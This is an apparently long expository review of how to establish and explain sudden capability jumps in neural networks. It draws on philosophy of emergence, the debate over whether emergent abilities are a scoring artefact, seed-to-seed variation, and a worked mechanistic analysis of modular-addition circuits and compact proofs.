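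The physicist Julian Schwinger thought that a fundamental theory should explain the few parameters of an intermediate theory, and that the intermediate theory, not the fundamental one, should deal directly with the raw data. Batterman and Green agree. Citing the philosopher Mark Wilson, they add that models at different scales can't simply be stacked, because they often rest on conflicting assumptions. For example, one model treats matter as granular and another treats it as continuous. They also cite Julia Bursten, who has questioned purely bottom-up accounts in nanoscience.

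In a neural network, the weights are comparable to the atoms in a steel beam, and the test score to the beam's bending. Circuits are in between, like the grains in the steel, which makes them a reasonable place to start. But the grains help explain the bending only when somebody uses them to calculate the steel's stiffness. Researchers should similarly be able to use a circuit to work out something about the test score, such as how high it will be when the circuit has half its final strength.

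### When details stop mattering

Philosophers say that coarse variables screen off further detail when they make it unnecessary. *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* (Woodward 2023), a commentary on Batterman's book *A Middle Way*, defines this in terms of experiments. If you fix the coarse variables, change the microscopic details without changing those variables, and the outcome stays the same, then the details are irrelevant to the outcome, given the coarse variables.

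The details still matter. Water would flow differently if the forces between its molecules were very different, even though, once we know its pressure, density and velocity, knowing what each molecule is doing adds nothing to our prediction of the flow.

For a network, the coarse variable might be the strength of a circuit. A researcher would hold that strength constant, alter the other weights, and see whether test accuracy changes. A strong correlation between circuit strength and accuracy across checkpoints would be weaker evidence, because other things also change during training.

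Woodward adds that screening off comes in degrees and depends on what you are trying to explain. The equations of fluid flow have the same form for oil and water, but each fluid has its own viscosity, which depends on its molecules. The classical theory of dilute gases explains much of their behaviour but predicts the wrong heat capacities, and correcting them requires quantum mechanics. In a network, a circuit's strength might screen off the other weights if you want to explain whether accuracy will rise, but not if you want to explain which examples the network will get wrong.

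Finding the same behaviour in two different systems also doesn't show that their details are unimportant. Woodward imagines humans and Martians whose minds follow the same psychological rules, although human brains are made of carbon compounds and Martian ones of silicon. In both species, any small change to the brain's wiring would break the rules, so the details matter enormously even though the behaviour is shared. Likewise, finding the same ability in two networks with different weights doesn't show that the weights are unimportant. To show that, researchers would also have to vary the weights in each network and find that the ability survives.

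### Emergence in systems that learn

Krakauer and colleagues apply this standard to language models. They want researchers who claim that an ability has emerged to identify coarse variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour and screen off the individual weights and activations. Test scores alone would never be enough. They list five conditions and use the word "emergence" when at least some of them hold:

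- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation, which allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- Compression: the system forms compressed representations internally and makes use of them.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a small "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode regularities.
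- Generalisation: the system can use what it acquired on one task to solve others.

Only criticality involves an abrupt change, and even there the change has to bring a new organisation. Krakauer and colleagues contrast this with a nearly complete program that does nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then runs perfectly. Performance jumps, but nothing has emerged, because the program has not reorganised itself and no simpler description of it has appeared. This is a serious alternative to a phase transition as an explanation for any capability jump. A circuit that needs two components might do nothing until both are in place, without needing the kind of feedback found in magnets.

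The paper applies the conditions to several proposed cases. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues don't accept this as emergence, because simple linear regression can do the same. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-type networks, which found that a statistical pattern in the weights changes qualitatively where the error peaks. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. There was no jump in size, but there may be a compressed description. A later analysis suggested that the supposed board was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues regard the evidence that the network relies on a board representation as weak.

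They also distinguish between knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour through their interactions alone. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when squeezed. In knowledge-in emergence, the system takes its complexity from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to this second group because training adjusts each weight individually to fit an enormous body of text. If the text already contains the structure that appears in the model, its appearance there is less surprising, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it has formed a coarse description or only absorbed many particulars.

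### How far the analogy with physics holds

Anderson doubted there was a useful parallel between the simplest cases in physics and complex biological and cultural ones. The parallel with trained networks is also weaker than the language of phase transitions suggests.

The block procedure works because spins are interchangeable and each has obvious neighbours to group it with. Replacing nine spins with their majority value loses very little information. In a neural network, training gives each weight its own value and often its own role, so averaging nine adjacent weights would usually destroy their function. Researchers have to discover which weights belong together, and they may find that no grouping works.

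The control parameter is also less simple than temperature, which is a single number that can change while the atoms stay the same. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a language model graph stands for a vast quantity of interdependent text, interdependent weights, or both. Training time is also hard to compare with temperature, because the magnet equation describes a system that has settled at a given temperature, whereas a network in training is still changing. A newly cooled magnet may take time to become magnetised, and a network's delay could resemble this lag more than the crossing of a critical temperature. The amount of training data is closer to temperature, because a researcher can fix it and train the network until it stops changing.

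In *Emergence*, the condensed matter physicist McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the parts do not. This definition is much looser than Krakauer and colleagues'. McKenzie also holds that nobody has shown discontinuity or universality to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. Almost any ability of a network is emergent by this definition, because no single weight can, for example, add numbers. Calling an ability emergent in this sense therefore does little to explain a jump in it.

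McKenzie points out that explaining emergent behaviour, from physics to economics, has repeatedly involved finding an intermediate scale at which fairly independent modules appear. In a 2025 blog post, *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models*, McKenzie notes that finding the right order parameter for a new state of matter has often taken brilliant insight and sometimes led to a Nobel Prize. It is therefore unsurprising that researchers struggle to agree on a measure that shows clear discontinuities in language models. McKenzie recommends toy models, which are simple enough to solve completely and can reveal the minimum a phenomenon requires.

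Havlík (2025) takes a more optimistic view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that networks are emergent in the same sense as physical, chemical and biological systems, because many simple parts interact nonlinearly. Part of the evidence is Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter the outcome of training as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This shows that training is chaotic. The molecules of a gas also move chaotically, yet a few bulk quantities predict what the gas will do, so a network's sensitivity to small changes cannot settle whether it has such quantities.

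Physics is therefore mainly useful for suggesting what to ask about networks. Someone who calls a jump a phase transition should be able to name the order parameter and the control parameter, and explain what feedback or other process makes the onset sharp. The rest of the theory, including its exponents and universality classes, applies only if experiments on networks support it.

### The six requirements

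No single work sets out the following requirements. They are a synthesis of what the philosophers and physicists above ask for.

1. A specified jump. The explanation states which ability rises, how researchers measure it, along which axis it rises, and what slower change they are comparing it with. Mechanists such as Craver and Krickel need this because relevance depends on a contrast. Physicists need it because the study of a transition begins with an order parameter and a control parameter.

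2. A mechanism. The explanation identifies the parts that produce the ability, what they do and how they are organised, with experiments showing that the network uses them. This comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver, and from Craver's test of mutual manipulability.

3. A causal link from the mechanism's formation to the jump. Researchers show that the ability rose because the mechanism formed, which usually means interfering with training. The source is Salmon's distinction between what a phenomenon consists of and what brought it about, together with the mechanists' demand that every arrow stand for a real activity.

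4. An account of suddenness. The explanation shows how small, smooth changes to the weights add up to a fast rise. The model for this is the physics of phase transitions, as in Anderson and the mean-field magnet, though the unfinished program of Krakauer and colleagues shows that feedback is not the only possibility.

5. An account of timing. The explanation says why the jump comes when it does and what would make it earlier or later. This is also an etiological matter in Salmon's sense. Physics shows why it needs separate treatment, since two fluids can share a critical exponent and have very different critical temperatures.

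6. An account of which details do not matter, and why. The explanation gives a few coarse variables that screen off the rest, and grounds for expecting the same behaviour in networks that differ in the details. This requirement comes from Batterman and Rice, from Woodward's experimental definition of screening off, and from Krakauer and colleagues.

A strict mechanist might call the sixth requirement optional, because an account of one network's mechanism and training could completely explain why it jumped at a particular step without mentioning other networks. The requirement becomes hard to avoid once someone uses that network to draw conclusions about another, as nearly everyone who studies small networks hopes to do.

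A follower of Batterman might object to the second requirement instead, and accept far less detail about the mechanism. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often explain a widespread pattern with a minimal model from the same universality class, rather than looking for a mechanism that all the systems share. On this view, a toy network could explain the jumps of much larger ones even if its circuit looked nothing like theirs, provided someone had shown that the differences don't matter. A mechanist would reply that, until researchers have looked inside the larger networks, the toy network shows only how they could work.

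## Step 1: Establish that there is a jump and say exactly what jumps

Before explaining a jump, an investigator has to describe it precisely enough for someone else to check. The description needs:

- the quantity measured, and how researchers score it
- the axis along which it rises: training steps in one run, model size, amount of training data, or successive products
- the length of the plateau and the width of the rise, in the units of that axis
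- the number of seeds, and how many of them show the rise

"Language models suddenly learn arithmetic" gives none of these. Olsson and colleagues' result for in-context learning comes much closer, since it specifies a gap in loss, an axis and a window of training. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether many reported jumps exist at all, and most of the argument is about these choices.

### The dispute over scoring

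Wei and colleagues plotted scores on an arithmetic test against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at the model with 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at 68 billion weights.

The three-digit addition figures given earlier, which climb from 1 to 80 per cent between 6 and 175 billion weights, come from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The figures are for GPT-3 models, whose overall loss fell smoothly across the same range. Ganguli and colleagues compared this contrast to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

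Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to apparent jumps. Giving a long answer credit only when every token is right can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general alternative explanation. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly with size. If an answer has *L* tokens and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. For ten tokens:

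| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 points to the exact-match score, while the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80.

Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.6 gives a perfect answer about 0.6 per cent of the time, so it is more likely than not to score zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra questions for two arithmetic tasks and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model they could query did better than chance. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly with model size.

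"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores. These were exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a model 1 if its most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers also created jumps on purpose. The error of some image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a cutoff.

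The same reasoning makes the jump in three-digit addition look much less sudden. If you treat each answer as three independent digits, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. For each tenfold increase in model size, exact accuracy rises by about 21 points between the first two models and 64 between the last two, whereas per-digit accuracy rises by about 64 points and then 44, so the acceleration disappears. This calculation is rough because some sums have four digits and real mistakes are not independent.

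### What the critics of the "mirage" found

Berti and colleagues question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If the right answer is 9724 and a model answers 2724, its answer is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of their smooth curves on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent look modest.

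*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a different objection, using the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result, and this is a good reason to keep reporting exact scores. But if gradual improvement and a strict scoring rule explain a steep curve, nobody needs to look for a sudden change inside the network.

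The better evidence against the mirage argument comes from jumps that still appear when performance is measured with a continuous score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted the results against each model's loss on its training text rather than against model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed, and models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of size. A Chinese exam and two sets of maths word problems had thresholds at nearly the same loss.

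On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option. It was less sharp under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, because that score began to improve before the threshold. Improvement after the threshold was also gradual, so the curve's slope changes abruptly there but its value doesn't jump.

Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models memorised almost none of the biographies until their share of the text, or the size of the model, passed a threshold, which also appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Such changes are hard to attribute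 to pass/fail scoring, though a change in vocabulary is not yet a new ability.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) points out that if a transformer has too few layers to solve a retrieval problem of a given difficulty, changing the score cannot help. Like Wei and colleagues' point about depth, this rules out only networks that are too shallow.

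Some recent evidence supports the sceptics. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two collections of public models, of 1,186 and 4,569, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. But these collections mix models with different designs and training data. If each family of models jumped at a different size, pooling them could make many sharp jumps look like a gradual rise.

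Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some cases but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

### Why the axis matters

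A capability can jump during the training of one network, or between separate networks of different sizes. An explanation of one kind of jump may not explain the other, because only the first is a change within a single network. Comparing successive products is even harder, because developers often change size, data and training method together.

For the same models, the choice of axis can move a jump or remove it. In Wei and colleagues' list, DeepMind's Gopher models did better than chance on a large part of MMLU at 280 billion weights, and its Chinchilla models did so at 70 billion. Training took about the same amount of compute in both cases. The ability therefore appears at a quarter of the size in Chinchilla when results are plotted by size, but at about the same point in both when they are plotted by compute.

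Whether a curve appears to jump also depends on the scale of the step axis. In Power and colleagues' most dramatic grokking run, accuracy on unseen examples improved mainly between about steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. This looks like a long plateau followed by a steep rise on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the rise takes about nine times as long as the plateau. The run is excellent evidence of delay, but those endpoints alone do not show a jump on a linear axis. For that, most of the rise would have to fall within a much narrower range of steps.

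In-context learning rises somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The rise therefore takes at most 2.5 billion tokens, which is as long as all the training before that window.

### What happens when you change the seed

The table below shows five invented training runs that differ only in their seed. Each run goes from 0 to 100 per cent between one checkpoint and the next.

| Training step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
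|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Someone who published only the average would report steady improvement, which happened in none of the runs.

The opposite mistake is easy to make with model size. Suppose that at five increasing sizes, the chance that a run learns the task is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and every run scores either 0 or 100. A researcher who trains one model at each size has about a 57 per cent chance of getting a curve that stays at 0, jumps once to 100 and stays there. The curve would suggest a critical size, even though the only change with size was that the probability of success rose by 20 percentage points at each step.

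Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that something like this happens in real networks. For each of a range of model sizes, they trained 200 small transformers, differing only in seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

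The exception was an increase from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. So the task did require a minimum model size, but most runs succeeded only at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size could easily have mistaken that larger size for the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is continuous, so exact scoring did not cause the split. They also reset the last attention layer and output layer of a real language model, Qwen2.5, 80 times, retrained it on a mixture of news text and exam questions, and saw a similar split. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies of the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the level of guessing. This is weaker evidence about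 normal training, since most of the model had already been trained.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, models of the same size succeeded at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models with 160 million weights succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers traced this change to attention patterns (see Step 3).

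Average benchmark scores can hide this variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined the same fifty runs and found that average accuracy at each size was very consistent, with only two outliers. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs can therefore have the same average score but get different questions right.

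### Jumps that a smooth curve conceals

Averaging over examples can hide jumps within a single run. If a network learns a thousand small skills abruptly but at different times, its overall loss can fall smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looked for such jumps by grouping examples whose loss fell at the same time. In a model learning three-digit addition, the groups corresponded to positions in the answer, such as the units or the tens. The paper then split each example's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which training had moved the weights. This also showed when the model learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not.

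To date the start of a jump, they look for the checkpoint *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *f* is the measured quantity and Δ is a chosen interval. The formula subtracts the change just before *t* from the change just after it. If a score goes 2, 3, 4, 40, 75 at successive checkpoints and Δ is one checkpoint, the formula's largest value is 36 − 1 = 35, at the third checkpoint, so the jump starts there. The formula gives an answer for almost any curve, including a smooth one, so we can use it to date a jump but not to establish that there is one.

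In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) measure how much the probabilities of a model's possible outputs change from one stretch of training to the next, so they don't have to choose a task in advance. They found that responses to different prompts changed at different times. But a sharp change in output may not reflect a change in ability. When they gave Pythia models a bare number as the prompt, the output changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the models read numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two.

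### A procedure for establishing a jump

1. Choose the quantity and the axis before looking for a jump. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 scores and 10 model families there are nearly 90,000 combinations, so some will look abrupt by chance.
2. Report a continuous score, such as the probability of the right answer, beside the exact one. Use enough test questions to distinguish a low score from zero.
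3. Separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and test without worked examples in the prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Otherwise a jump might reflect one kind of question or a change in how well the model uses the examples.
4. Train several seeds, plot every run separately, and give the share that succeed. Even ten seeds can mislead: if one run in ten fails on average, all ten will succeed about 35 per cent of the time.
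5. Save enough checkpoints, or train enough sizes, to have several points inside the rise. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so any rise that fits between two of them looks vertical.
6. Track something inside the network as well as its score. Step 2 derives such a measure for modular addition.

An apparent jump probably comes from the measurement if:

- it disappears when you give partial credit for the same outputs
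- it gets steeper as the required answers get longer
- the plateau consists of zeros on a small test
- it depends on one run per size, or on two widely spaced points

The measurement is probably hiding a jump if:

- individual runs rise steeply at different times while their average slopes gently
- runs of the same size fall into two groups, with few near the average
- the loss on particular groups of examples drops abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly
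- an internal measure changes sharply while the test score barely moves

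## Step 2: Identify the mechanism, worked through on modular addition

Once a jump is established, the investigator has to find the mechanism behind the new ability. This takes five steps:

1. Propose parts, and an operation for each.
2. Check that the network uses them.
3. Check what each part does.
4. Check how the parts fit together.
5. Measure how much of the behaviour the account leaves unexplained.

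Researchers can easily stop too early, because success at one step can look like success at the next. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to distinguish what each step establishes. Researchers may decode information from a network's internal activity even though the network never uses it. If removing a part changes the output, the part is causally relevant, but the removal doesn't show what the part was doing. Knowing every part's role doesn't show how the roles depend on each other. Hu and colleagues add that each result depends partly on the measurement. Activation patching, for example, can give different answers depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the effect.

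### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 7 works like moving the hand of a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6. To add 3 and 5, you start the hand at 3 and move it forward five places. It passes 0 and stops at 1, which is 8 modulo 7. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied do something similar, using sines and cosines to represent positions on the circle.

Call the modulus *p*. A frequency *k* is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes: one place if *k* is 1, two places if *k* is 2. The number *a* then sits at the angle A = 2π*ka*/*p*, and *b* and each possible answer *c* have angles B and C in the same way. The algorithm is:

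1. Turn *a* and *b* into cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B.
2. Combine them to get the position of the sum, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Compare this position with each possible answer, using cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.
4. Do this at several frequencies and add the results.

The score of each answer *c* is therefore a sum of terms cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), one for each frequency *k*. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. When *p* is prime, that happens only for the right answer.

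For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the angles are about 154 and 257 degrees. The cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores are:

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
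| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large, and Nanda and colleagues used 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, which scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Their main network uses five frequencies. If you weight them equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong answer about 1.4.

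### Finding the waves

That network is a one-layer transformer whose four attention heads feed into 512 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total only if it is positive. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon fitted its training sums perfectly, but answered the other sums correctly only after about 10,000 epochs.

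The researchers looked for structure by taking Fourier transforms of the network's weights and activity. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies for a modulus of 113 had appreciable strength in the embedding. The attention weights, the neurons' activity and the final scores also rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed.

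Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method examines. For modular addition, the account is much simpler in terms of frequencies than in terms of single neurons and heads, which are the obvious parts to start with. Frequency 14, for example, is spread over 44 neurons.

### Checking that the network uses them

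Only five of the six frequencies in the embedding (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant part later in the network, and Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. Anyone who examined only the embedding would have counted the sixth as well, mistakenly assuming that the network uses all the information that can be decoded from it. The same problem arises in neuroscience. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, although only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

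The ablations confirm that the five key frequencies matter:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the key frequencies' part of the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove that part and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without the key frequencies the network does worse than chance. Removing even one key frequency from the scores raises the loss significantly. The improvements in the second and third rows are much less important than they look, because the unaltered network already gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998 per cent.

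Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four other seeds. Each network had three or four key frequencies, which differed from seed to seed. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

### Working out what each part does

An ablation can mislead researchers about a part's role. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain where sudden silencing disrupts singing, yet the bird recovers its song if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so it didn't isolate what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head in a neural network poses a different problem, because later parts sometimes compensate for the missing head.

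Removing the attention heads from the addition network raises the loss to 24.3, which shows that the heads are necessary. It doesn't show whether they multiply two waves or only amplify them, because either kind of head could be necessary. Nanda and colleagues distinguished the two by working out the form of each head's activity.

A head's output depends on how much attention it pays to each number and on what it copies from that number. In two of the heads, both vary as waves of the same frequency, and multiplying them gives the products of sines and cosines used in the algorithm's second step. The other two heads have attention patterns that cancel each other out, so together they amplify and pass on all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network needs this amplification because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

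They then compared the neurons with the formula. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy.

The neurons for frequency 14 affect the final scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine of frequency 14, and the same holds for the other groups. From the neurons onwards, the circuit is therefore close to five separate calculations, which the network combines only when it adds up the scores. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the weights between neurons and scores with an error under 0.55 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues measured what the neurons send along each pattern, the expected wave in *a* + *b* explained 93 to 98 per cent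 of it.

This is strong evidence about organisation, because we would expect different connections if the same parts were arranged differently. For comparison, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the two halves of a brain region that prepares a mouse's movements. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time. This showed that each half could restore the other, which a list of what each half does would not have revealed.

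### Measuring what is left over

Nanda and colleagues approximated the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines from the algorithm. The sum explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Replacing the actual scores with the approximation reduced the loss to about a fifth of its original value.

The fit to the scores is stronger evidence for the account than the lower loss, because any correct method of addition would lower the loss. The lower loss does show that the missing 5 per cent wasn't helping the network to add.

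The account also left out a more basic step, how the neurons multiply waves. Two of the heads multiply the waves at frequencies 35 and 52, so the neurons have to compute the products for the other three frequencies. Nanda and colleagues showed only that the neurons' activity contains these products. A neuron just adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, so it is not obvious how a layer of them could multiply.

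Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a related circuit. Their networks add modulo 59 and have fixed attention, so the heads can only average the two numbers' waves. The average is a wave at half the angle the network needs, so the neurons have to double the angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task (see Step 6).

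They do this roughly the way people estimate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. The exact area is a multiple of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), the score in the original algorithm. In the main network, the sum of the rectangles differed from the exact area by only 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks with different seeds. In 100 of the total 151, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as the account requires.

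They made another discovery by investigating what the formula for the averaging circuit left unexplained. It explained 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, while Nanda and colleagues' formula, which describes a different circuit, explained 98 per cent. The difference came from a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave supports the right answer for pairs of numbers where the averaging circuit almost fails.

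### Turning an explanation into a proof

The percentage of variation explained doesn't show whether the unexplained part could change an answer. A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

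You can always prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running it on every input, in this case nearly 17 million. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it removes the need to check many cases separately. The proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover, which in effect ablates the unexplained parts by setting them to whatever values reduce accuracy the most.

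The networks work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. Gross and colleagues used varying amounts of this account in 102 proof strategies, including these three:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's three main pathways separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
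| Also use what each pathway does | 70.2% | 2 million |

The last proof is by far the shortest, but it guarantees an accuracy much lower than the networks' real accuracy. This is partly because, if an explanation simplifies several sets of weights and is slightly wrong about each, the proof must allow for all the errors adding up in the same harmful direction. In the real network they mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why not.

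Proofs can also help to choose between rival accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two conflicting explanations of such networks already existed, one by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either, so they combined the two, using structure that both had overlooked. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks.

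A high guarantee is therefore very good evidence for an explanation, but a low one is harder to interpret because the proof technique may be at fault. For the rectangles in the addition networks, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, although the measured error was 3 to 5 per cent. They had correctly described what the neurons compute but had no efficient way to prove that errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

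### When several circuits fit equally well

Several explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two inner layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

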